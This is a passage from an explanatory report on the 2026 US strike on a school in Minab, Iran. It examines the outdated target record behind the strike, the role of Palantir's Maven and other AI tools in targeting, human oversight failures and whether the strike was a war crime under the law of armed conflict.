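The no-strike list may have been unreliable too. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, said the list was known to be out of date and that work to update it stopped under Hegseth, according to AP's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. The Pentagon's civilian-protection office had started that work with a staff of 30 civilians. Officials have not said publicly whether the school was on the list.

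An inspector general's report found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws that require it to maintain a policy on civilian casualties and run a centre devoted to protecting civilians.

The mistake predated the cuts. The analyst reportedly noticed the school in 2019, almost six years before Hegseth took office, but the larger teams did not correct the entry before he cut them. They might never have reviewed this site, because they could not check every target on a list that went back decades.

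Confirming that targets were military was part of the team's job, and commanders would have needed the team most during an attack on hundreds of sites in a densely populated province or city. One person at CENTCOM could not have done that work for a war with thousands of targets. The cuts removed a realistic chance of catching the error, though nobody can show that a full team would have caught it.

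### How the Pentagon and the DIA replied

Officials have neither confirmed nor denied most of these reports. On 11 March CENTCOM and the Pentagon declined to comment to The New York Times, and the DIA referred questions to the Pentagon. The Pentagon also declined to answer Reuters' questions about the decision to target the compound. After CNN's report in July, a White House official said only that the investigation was continuing.

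Asked by Bloomberg about the DIA's databases, a spokesperson said the agency's assigned analysts carried out thorough analysis, but did not directly address the flaws in MIDB or the delay to MARS. The response also did not explain why repeated reviews left the school's entry unchanged.

According to Airwars, the United States had said by June that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base. In July Trump told Fox News that "it is possible" old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, though he doubted that any report could be conclusive.

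A US official told Cohen anonymously that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The official said this was why the inquiry needed more time.

### Which explanation is best supported?

An outdated target record is the best-supported explanation. Several news organisations reported it from their own sources, and the satellite images are independently consistent with it. The attack hit the school and the clinic, the two parts of the old compound that had been walled off for civilian use. Planners who relied on an old outline of the base would have treated both as military buildings.

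The reports of ignored warnings come from one news organisation, which cited three anonymous sources. The evidence for the 2019 note comes mainly from one investigation, though CNN's source on the surveillance tool partly supports it. The "factory" label has a single source and is the least certain of these claims.

Analysts and commanders each had a reason to blame the other, but both accounts can be true. The wrong entry endangered the school, and the decision to use unchecked data allowed the strike to go ahead.

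The DIA would normally have examined all the satellite images and other intelligence after a strike like this, but according to Cohen's sources, nobody had asked it to by early July. The US official said the Pentagon's inquiry was meant to replace that review because an independent body needed to investigate. The DIA would otherwise have been assessing a strike that had relied on its own data.

### Did anyone mean to hit a school?

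Iranian officials have presented the strike as deliberate. Ali Bahreini, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, argued in Al Jazeera that a precision missile had hit the school at the exact moment children were there. Al Jazeera's own investigation also described the targeting as likely "deliberate".

The evidence suggests that American forces aimed at the building, as the UN fact-finding mission found. *Analysis suggests school was hit amid U.S. strikes on Iranian naval base* (Browne and Boxerman, 2026) reports that Bryant reviewed satellite images and concluded that "picture perfect" strikes had hit all the damaged buildings, including the school.

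But they could have done so while believing it was a naval facility. The timing does not show that they knew about the children either, because the missiles hit the school during a wave of strikes on the whole compound.

The 2019 note is the best evidence that anyone in the US government knew about the school before the attack. If it had reached the commanders who approved the strike, the case for a deliberate attack would be much stronger, but according to the reports, it stayed in a separate system. The reports rely on officials, who would rather admit a mistake than a deliberate attack on children. However, these officials also accused senior commanders of ignoring warnings, which reflects badly on the military.

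There is also no clear motive. Destroying a school full of children would have brought no obvious military benefit and was certain to damage the United States politically. Some pupils came from IRGC families, but there is no evidence that American planners knew this or chose the building because of it.

A mistake is therefore much more likely than a deliberate attack on schoolchildren, but it may have been avoidable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that many entries were too old to rely on and chose to attack before anyone had checked them.

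## Did artificial intelligence help select the school?

Software probably helped put the school among the targets for the first day of the war, but no public evidence shows that it made the original mistake. In September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review reportedly said that Palantir's Maven Smart System had recommended the site, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. When Maven recommended the site, the military's records had been wrong about the building for years.

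The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of this account comes from anonymous sources. The public argument is also hard to follow because people often confuse four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The US military used AI in the war | Certain: senior officers and officials have said so |
| AI handled this target | Probable: anonymous sources close to the review say Maven recommended it |
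| AI wrongly identified the building | Unsupported: the error was already in the military's records |
| Reliance on AI weakened human checks | Plausible: the same sources say so, but few details are public |

The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, is an example of this confusion. It starts with Maven's role in the first day's strikes and treats the bombing of the school as a result of the software's recommendations. When the summary appeared in April, there was very little public evidence that Maven had recommended the school.

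### What does Maven do?

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Maven Smart System came out of the project. The most detailed public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which drew partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

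Maven puts satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and other intelligence on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. Computer-vision models search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets.

The software can also suggest and rank targets to attack. Once a user picks one, it compares the available aircraft, ships and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program.

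No public description suggests that Maven can order a strike by itself. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels its vision models produce, and users choose the target and weapon and give the order. For a site chosen in advance, such as the Minab compound, military lawyers and a commander should also have reviewed the target.

Maven appeals mainly because it saves labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000.

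CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercises only weakly support that conclusion, because they do not show how often a team of 20 would notice that a record was wrong. Commanders can use the time such software saves to check targets more thoroughly or to process more targets.

### What was Claude's part?

Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, is a large language model, a kind of AI that answers questions and works with text. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS found that Claude had supplied Maven's language features since then. News organisations reported that the military used Claude through Maven during the war in Iran.

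Accounts of what Claude did there vary. Albergotti described a limited role, scanning and summarising documents. The Arms Control Association wrote that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It said that after an attack, the system could read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

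These accounts are compatible, because a model can sort a list without checking whether each entry is correct. If an officer asked for every naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz, a correct search of the database would include any building wrongly listed there as a naval facility.

Critics suspected Claude soon after the strike, partly because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. No public evidence connects Claude to the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target, contrary to widespread early reports.

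The US military used at least one language model besides Claude in the war. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the Trump administration said in a federal lawsuit that it had used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran. The administration was defending one of Musk's data centres, so it had a reason to stress the military value of his AI. The filing is good evidence that the military used AI in the war, but not that any model handled the Minab target.

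### How fast was the campaign?

More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, a pace CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace fell to between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2026). That fits the White House's total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. O'Connor gives the same total for "the one-month mark", which is about a week too early.

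Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview on 11 October that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person can now do it in four hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from about four hours of work per strike to about 14 seconds.

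Sankar was talking about planning strikes, which is different from checking that a target has been correctly identified. A military could plan a strike in four hours and still spend weeks checking the target. But 14 seconds of planning is too short for anyone to examine the site, so any real check has to happen at another stage.

Planners almost certainly chose the Minab compound before the war began. It was a fixed site that the United States had probably had on file for decades, and the missiles hit the school only about 95 minutes into the war. The pace of the first day can therefore give a misleading picture of what happened there. The relevant rush was in the weeks before the war, when senior officials were reportedly pressing junior officers for more targets.

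### Did Maven recommend the school?

On 11 March, Admiral Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in a video briefing that AI tools helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". The same day, American officials told The New York Times that the error at the school was unlikely to be "the result of new technology" and called it human error.

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, agreed a week later. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images to build target lists. Albergotti pointed out that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was neither.

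That is a good reason to doubt that AI discovered the target, but it does not rule out a role for AI in the strike. Albergotti himself says that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and it could do this with sites that people had listed years earlier.

In April, the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in the war. In May, an Arms Control Association article called AI's role in the school strike unclear, but also said that the school had been on an "AI-generated target list". It attributed the claim about the list to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, but the March reports of that assessment blamed an outdated record and did not mention such a list.

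In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that gave a fuller account, based on people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these people said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then recommended it among the sites for the first day.

International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) covered the same review, but its headline is overstated. The article describes reliance on Palantir's system as one of three contributing causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-protection staff. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed Maven.

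The report that Maven recommended the school comes from one news organisation's anonymous sources, but it is credible because those sources were close to the review and Maven was the military's main targeting software. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If that is right, Maven probably supported this strike too, although "supported" could mean as little as showing the target on a map.

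"Recommended" is also vague. The reported order of events suggests that the software took an existing entry from the military's records and added it to the plan for the first day. An officer could have done the same with a spreadsheet. It would have been a more serious failure if Maven had analysed recent images of the site and still proposed it, but nobody has reported that it did.

### Who made the final decision?

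David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of CENTCOM, told a conference held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike the school. According to EconoTimes, Petraeus said AI had helped with the targeting, and his remarks were his own assessment.

He is very probably right. American procedure requires a commander's approval, and Bloomberg's sources also described people making decisions with advice from software. Critics of Maven mostly accept that a person approved the strike, but they question whether that person had the time and information to reject it.

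Sankar defended Palantir in a similar way in the October interview. "People jump immediately to something like AI picking the targets," he said. "That's not what's happening." He described targeting as a process. This is consistent with the report that Maven recommended the school, because a recommendation is not an order. But the difference matters much less if staff accept nearly every recommendation, and the military has not published how often they reject one.

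### Did AI misidentify the building?

The building's history makes it unlikely that artificial intelligence helped select the school. A wall separated the building from the base by October 2016 at the latest, so the military's description of it was out of date before the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also describes the basic problem as an intelligence record that did not reflect changes to the site.

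An AI analysis of new images could have added a second mistake by wrongly confirming the old label. No official quoted in the press has described this, and the known facts can be explained without it.

People also make such mistakes without AI, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. O'Connor compares Minab with 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

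### How a wrong record gets through a fast system

The reported facts about the school show how a correct search and a careful approval could still end in a strike on children. Some details of the process are secret, so this account is simplified.

An analyst correctly enters a building in the database as part of an IRGC naval base. The building is later walled off and becomes a school, but nobody updates the entry.

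Years later the president decides to attack Iran's navy, and planners need a list of naval sites. The software searches the records and finds the building because its entry matches their request. Better search software would make this more likely, because it would not miss an obscure building in Minab that a tired officer might overlook.

The program ranks the site, and planners match it with a missile. The building is then one of hundreds of entries on a screen, some of which may be a week old and others ten years old. CNN's sources said the military's systems warned officers about old entries, but it is unclear whether Maven showed those warnings beside its recommendations.

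A reviewer then checks the file, which lists the building as a military facility. A lawyer concludes that the United States may attack a naval facility during a war with Iran. The commander sees that the reviewer and the lawyer both agree with the software's output, and signs.

The three opinions given to the commander all depend on the same old entry, although they appear separate. A second or third signature would not help catch an error in it if everyone who signed had read the same file.

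### Did reliance on AI weaken the checks?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a think tank in London, warned that it could make approving targets "a mere formality". The claim that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much describes the same problem.

A human check can fail even without automation bias. In the example above, an alert, sceptical reviewer could still approve the strike because nothing in the file looks wrong. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Training could help with that, but a reviewer also needs a reason to doubt a particular site, which usually has to come from new information.

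Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. He also warned that when software does so much of the work, a flaw in how it combines intelligence can have outsized effects. A program that mistakenly gives old and new entries equal weight will make that mistake for every site on the list.

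Bloomberg's sources gave some support to the argument about time. According to EconoTimes, they said Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. They also said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the school before the strike, and blamed staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. These specialists were the people most likely to look for a school. Their absence was a management decision that would have been dangerous with or without AI.

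The human checks also seem to have failed for reasons unrelated to trust in AI. Analysts reportedly did not correct the school's entry in several reviews, and commanders reportedly ignored warnings about old data.

Maven may have contributed more by increasing the number of targets. With slower tools, planners might have prepared strikes on only a few hundred sites for the first day. They would probably have put missile launchers and air defences first, and the Minab compound might have waited. Analysts would then have had more time to find the school. But commanders could also have assigned more people and attacked just as many sites, so this is a guess.

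Evidence from Somalia does not settle whether AI helped select the school. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined the US military's early use of AI there. It found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI makes targeting safer, but it does not show that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

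Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that only copies how the military already works can speed up such errors. He worried less about whether a person or a machine makes the decision than about whether anyone checks the results afterwards.

Hudson also argues that when a strike causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Strikes in Iran continued at hundreds a day after the school was destroyed, and in March the Pentagon moved to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget.

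### Could software have caught the mistake?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Either method could probably have worked, but only if someone had set it up to check every target.

The more obvious method is image comparison, in which a program lines up an old picture of a site with a new one and marks what has changed. Comparing pictures from 2013 and 2026 would have shown the school's new wall, gates and football pitch. But staff normally used the military's comparison software, the tool most likely to reveal the school, only after a reviewer had noticed something odd about a site.

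The choice of the first picture also matters. If the program had started from the military's own images, reportedly from about 2019, the comparison would have shown little change at the school, but it should have shown the new walls around the clinic, which might have led an analyst to look again at the whole compound. The program could have found the school directly only if it had started with a picture from when the database entry was still correct.

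Automatic comparison would also produce many false alarms, because most military bases change over ten years as soldiers put up sheds and repair roofs. An analyst would have to decide which changes mattered, and doing that for thousands of targets takes staff. The program could reduce the work by looking for signs of civilian use, such as playgrounds or a new entrance from the street.

An internet search would have taken less effort, and the school had its own website. A program could search for schools and clinics near each set of coordinates before an attack. But Maven runs on classified networks, so the military would have to bring in public data for it to search. The school's published address also placed it "behind Asef Brigade", and some online maps still marked the spot as a barracks, so a careless search might have seemed to confirm the military's record.

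Iran could also put false schools on public maps to protect real bases, so a match should stop the strike until a person has looked at a recent image, rather than remove the target automatically. Checking one building this way might take a few minutes.

If a surveillance tool did detect the changes in Minab, as one of CNN's sources said, the military already had software that could spot the problem, but that software was not connected to the list its planners used.

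Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Palantir now seems to see a market for such features. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (18 November 2026) describes the company's focus on civilian protection and links it to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. Better alerts could help prevent another strike like this one if commanders act on them.

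## Was the strike a war crime?

The strike almost certainly broke the law of war, because the US military had the time and the means to find out that the building was a school. Whether anyone committed a war crime is less certain and depends on what the people who planned and approved the strike knew. The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that they acted recklessly, which it treated as a war crime. The evidence that was public in March pointed only to negligence, which makes an attack unlawful but not usually criminal.

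A state breaks the law of war when its forces do what the law forbids, and it then owes reparation to the victims. Individuals commit war crimes, and a court has to establish each defendant's state of mind. Attacking a school is a war crime if the attacker meant to hit a civilian building, but a mistake needs more analysis. Press accounts often leave out the attacker's state of mind. The American Prospect (2026), for example, wrote that attacks on civilian buildings such as schools are considered war crimes.

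### What must an attacker do?

Most of the detailed rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but lawyers widely regard the relevant rules as customary law, which binds every state. According to Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), the United States does not dispute that the rule on precautions is customary law.

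The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) explains that a civilian building becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. This test applies to the situation at the time of the attack, so the building's past as a command headquarters was irrelevant by 2026, as were the jobs of the pupils' parents. No public evidence shows that the school contributed to Iranian military operations.

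If an attacker doubts whether a school is being used for military purposes, the law presumes that it is not. This presumption would not have applied to an officer whose file described the Minab school as a naval building, because that officer would have had no doubt about its use.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also choose weapons and timing that limit harm to civilians, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the law does not demand perfect intelligence.

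Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Opinio Juris argues that this rule does not apply to Minab, because planners who think they are attacking a naval building do not expect civilian deaths. Just Security similarly argues that a planner could have estimated the risk to civilians as minimal, but that the estimate was only as good as the checks behind it. Proportionality would matter more if the planners had known about the school and aimed at the base next door, but the missiles were aimed at the school building and hit it.

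That also rules out the common defence of "collateral damage", which means harm to civilians from an attack on something else. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the term cannot cover a school that was itself the object of a precision strike.

### Could the attackers have known it was a school?

On 7 March, a week after the strike, Human Rights Watch called for it to be investigated as a war crime. It said the investigation should include whether those responsible should have known that a school was there and would be full before midday. It had not yet seen any American findings and did not say that a crime had taken place.

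Amnesty International went further on 16 March and concluded that the United States had violated the law by failing to take all feasible precautions. Journalists and researchers had quickly established from satellite images that the school had been separate from the base since at least 2016. Amnesty's main argument was that the US military, which had far better intelligence, could have done the same and should then have decided not to attack.

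The comparison is slightly unfair to the planners, since the researchers knew which building to examine, while the military had thousands. But the military needed only a routine check of each building before firing at it, not a reason to suspect this particular school.

The US military's targeting manual already required such a check, according to Just Security. Officers must use current data and review intelligence from all sources, not just accept a database label. Just Security concludes that using years-old data is hard to reconcile with a duty to do "everything feasible", especially for a fixed building whose conversion was visible in unclassified images.

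The United States chose when to start the war and could have left fixed sites like this one for later. This makes it much harder to defend the planners by arguing that feasibility depends on the time and staff available, and that both were short before a huge first day of strikes. That argument would be a good defence for a pilot under fire, or for a commander whose troops needed immediate help.

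Using Maven did not lower the standard either. Software can help verify a target, but the people who plan and approve the attack still have the legal duty to verify it.

Amnesty also suggested striking at night, when the school would have been empty. To take that precaution, someone would have had to know that children used the building by day, so the suggestion shows how the deaths could have been avoided rather than what a misinformed planner should have done.

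By late March, several organisations considered the strike unlawful but not yet proven to be a war crime. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights group of judges and lawyers, called the attack unlawful and asked for an investigation of a "potential war crime". Human Rights Watch (2026) took much the same position at the UN on 27 March, saying that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions.

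### Does an honest mistake excuse the attack?

Lawyers disagree about how the rule of distinction treats mistakes. On the stricter view, the target must actually be a military objective, so the attack on the school was a breach even if everyone involved thought it was a barracks. The US military considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military.

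The disagreement matters little here because the American version also requires the belief to be reasonable. The planners may have honestly believed that the school was a naval building, but that belief rested on a record at least nine years out of date, and commanders had reportedly ignored warnings to recheck such records. According to Just Security, failing to verify the target is a separate breach from attacking a civilian building.

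An individual officer may have a better excuse than the state. A lawyer who reviewed the file could reasonably have assumed that someone had checked the entry, and a sailor who launched the missile had no practical way to examine the building. The state is responsible for the combined conduct of all of them, including the analysts who left the entry unchanged and the commanders who were in a hurry. A state can therefore clearly break the law even if no individual committed a crime.

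For individuals, the result depends mainly on their state of mind.

| State of mind | What it would mean at Minab | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone knew the building was a school and ordered the strike on it | War crime |
| Recklessness | Someone knew there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian and went ahead | War crime in the UN mission's view; probably not under the Rome Statute |
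| Negligence | Nobody knew, but proper checks would have revealed the school | Breach by the state; possibly dereliction of duty under US military law |
| Reasonable mistake | Proper checks failed to reveal the school | No breach of the duty to take precautions |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and its crime of attacking civilian objects covers only attacks directed at them "intentionally". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful but a negligent one could not.

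Just Security concluded in March that the known facts fell "well short" of the Rome Statute's threshold, because apparently nobody in the chain of command knew about the school. It considered dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member knew, or should have known, of a duty to keep the data current and failed to carry it out, but not that the person meant to hit a school.

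Amnesty said that if the attackers had failed to identify the school, they were grossly negligent. If they knew a school stood beside the base and attacked without proper precautions, it said, they recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack, which would have to be investigated as a war crime. In September the UN mission took a position between these two. In its view, the attackers were reckless if they knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, even if they did not know about the school.

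### Why did the UN mission find a war crime?

In a report to the Human Rights Council dated 14 September (A/HRC/63/61), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Shalev) that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property.

The mission found that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. It also considered the school "clearly identifiable", according to Global Issues, so proper verification would have revealed it. The mission concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

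The mission did not find that anyone had set out to kill schoolchildren. In March, however, its chair, Sara Hossain, had said there were reasonable grounds to believe that Israel intentionally attacked a civilian object when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The mission's choice of a different crime for Minab suggests that it saw the strike as a reckless mistake.

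UN inquiries usually find "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened when reliable and consistent information would lead a careful, reasonable person to believe it did. Judges at the International Criminal Court use the same phrase as their test for issuing an arrest warrant, but to convict, they must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. The mission's finding is therefore roughly strong enough to justify opening a criminal case, but not to decide one. The mission also named a country as the perpetrator, while a prosecutor would have to show what particular people knew.

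The conclusion about awareness is the hardest to prove. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had to judge what American officers knew without their account. The best public evidence is CNN's July report that commanders bypassed warnings about old data.

If that report is right, commanders knew that some of their targets might no longer be military. Anyone who attacks hundreds of buildings using ten-year-old records can expect some of the records to be wrong. But a commander could have believed that old naval bases were still naval bases, and most probably were. A court would have to decide whether a general warning about old data made the commander aware of a substantial risk at this building.

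According to Just Security's analysis, written before the warnings became public, holding commanders responsible for the crime would probably require evidence that they had been specifically warned about the wrong label. The July report comes closer to such evidence but does not provide it. The 2019 note about the changes at the school would provide it if investigators could show that one of the commanders had seen the note.

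The mission's use of the word "indiscriminate" is also open to question. The word usually describes an attack that is not aimed at a specific military objective, such as the shelling of a whole town, but the missiles at Minab were aimed at a single building. The label can still fit, because an attacker who doesn't properly check what a building is may not be aiming at a military objective. However, this use is less common, and the Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

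Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the mission's finding as a "reckless failure of target verification". According to the article's summary, the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. This criticism concerns the mission's argument and not necessarily its conclusion.

### The case against a war crime

The Trump administration has not offered a legal defence of the strike. Its officials usually reply that the United States never targets civilians. If true, that would rebut an accusation of intentional murder, but not the charge that the military failed to check its target.

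A better defence is that those involved were mistaken about the facts. The US war crimes statute covers murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury on civilians, but excludes collateral damage and deaths caused by a lawful attack. These exclusions do not fit the deaths at the school well, since they were not collateral damage and the attack was probably unlawful. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the accused intended to kill civilians, and someone who thought they were destroying a naval building did not intend that.

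This is a strong argument under American criminal law, at least on what is publicly known. As a general rule, though, it rewards commanders for not checking, because the less they check, the harder it is to prove that they knew about the civilians. Treating recklessness as a crime partly solves this problem, because a commander who ignores a warning cannot then rely on not having known.

Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law cannot provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. Minab fits that argument because, although outsiders could show within days that the building was a school, most of the evidence about what commanders knew is in American files.

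### The Kunduz hospital

The closest American precedent is the attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. A US gunship fired on the hospital, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a building held by insurgents and, going by sight, mistook the hospital for it.

Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) lists several missed checks. The crew apparently either had no list of protected sites on board or did not check the hospital against it. Commanders at headquarters failed to check the coordinates against their own no-strike list, which would have revealed the mistake. Once the firing began, hospital staff and MSF officials called and texted the US military, but it took a long time to stop the attack.

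In April 2016 the Pentagon released its investigation, which found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, with penalties that included reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of CENTCOM, said the attack was not a war crime because that label was typically reserved for intentional acts.

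By the same reasoning, the Pentagon could admit that the Minab strike broke the law but deny that it was a crime. But Kunduz is a precedent only for how the US military judges itself. No court reviewed Votel's view, and the UN mission's finding on Minab conflicts with it.

The Minab planners also had less excuse in that their target was a fixed compound they could have studied for weeks, while the Kunduz crew was supporting troops on the ground at night and had to decide quickly. But Kunduz was worse in another respect, because MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates. There is no evidence that anyone in Iran had done the same for the school.

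### Were the afternoon strikes lawful?

Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, even after they have approved a target. Just Security asked whether anyone had reassessed the school between the first missile and the later ones. The missiles likely hit the school less than a minute apart, and if so, nobody could realistically have done this.

The question applies better to the second wave, which came while families and rescuers were searching the rubble. If American commanders knew these people were there, they had a duty to reconsider further strikes on the compound. If they didn't know, investigators would need to ask whether the commanders had made any reasonable effort to find out what the first wave had hit.

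The IRGC navy's health command ran the clinic hit that afternoon, but this did not make the clinic a lawful target. The law protects medical facilities even when they belong to the armed forces. They lose that protection only if they are used to harm the enemy, and even then the attacker must normally give a warning first. As with the school, criminal responsibility would depend on whether the attackers knew what the building was.

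### Did Iran break the law too?

Iran also had duties to the children. As far as feasible, a government must keep civilians under its control away from military objectives and avoid placing military objectives in populated areas. Amnesty concluded that Iran should not have put the school in a building beside an IRGC compound.

The base was there before the school, which supports that criticism. The authorities also kept the school open during the American military build-up in early 2026, when an attack was a realistic possibility. Iran could have moved the pupils or closed the school temporarily.

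Some points count in Iran's favour. The duty applies only as far as feasible, and the school opened in peacetime. Many countries put schools for the children of military families near barracks, and the US Defense Department runs schools on many of its own bases. If the Minab compound was mainly administrative, local officials may also have thought it an unlikely target.

Using civilians as human shields is a more serious accusation, because it requires an intention to use their presence to protect a military site. No public evidence shows that Iran intended this. The new wall and separate street entrances suggest that the authorities wanted to separate the school from the base, though they left it dangerously close.

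Even a clear Iranian breach would not have made the school a lawful target. Under the law of war, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. The United States could attack military objectives in the compound next door, but it still had to verify that each building it targeted was a military objective and take account of the children nearby.

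## Who has investigated, and has anyone been held to account?

There is no public record of the US military disciplining anyone over the strike or offering the families money. The military opened a formal inquiry in March and reportedly had findings by April, but had published none of them by early December. Members of Congress have asked for answers several times, with little result. A Tehran court began hearing the families' lawsuit on 24 November, but they are unlikely to collect any damages it awards.

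### The Pentagon inquiry

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment in three phases. For the Minab strike, they finished the first two within a week, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, an account of CNN's reporting in July. These phases answered basic questions, such as whether the strike had hit and damaged its intended target. The answer can be yes even when the building hit is a school, if the missile lands where planners aimed it. The early assessments also supported the view that the strike was American.

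Hegseth announced the formal inquiry on 13 March. Three US officials told Reuters that the military calls it a "15-6", after Army Regulation 15-6. In such an inquiry, a commander appoints an officer to interview witnesses, collect records and write findings and recommendations. The officer needs to establish only what probably happened, not prove it beyond reasonable doubt. After a legal review, the commander can accept, change or reject the findings, or send them back for more work.

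A 15-6 is an administrative procedure, so it cannot convict anyone. Commanders can use its findings to reprimand people or remove them from their posts, and its evidence can lead to a criminal investigation and a court martial. An earlier inquiry, into the Kunduz strike, led to discipline but no prosecutions. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

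The general leading the Minab inquiry, whose name is not public, comes from outside CENTCOM. But the findings went in April to CENTCOM, the command responsible for the strike. It is unclear who has the final say over the report's conclusions.

Officials have since given conflicting impressions of how close the inquiry is to completion. NBC News reported in June that the inquiry was in its final stages (KABC, *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026). On 10 July, Mabourakh (2026), in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, accused the Trump administration of stonewalling the public. Three days later, a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was ongoing.

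Both descriptions may be partly right. The general could have finished in April while CENTCOM kept the inquiry open to examine why the school was on the target list, which is roughly how a US official explained the delay to CNN. Trump's remark in late June that he had not read the report suggests that some version of it existed. Whatever the cause of the delay, an open inquiry gives officials a reason not to answer questions.

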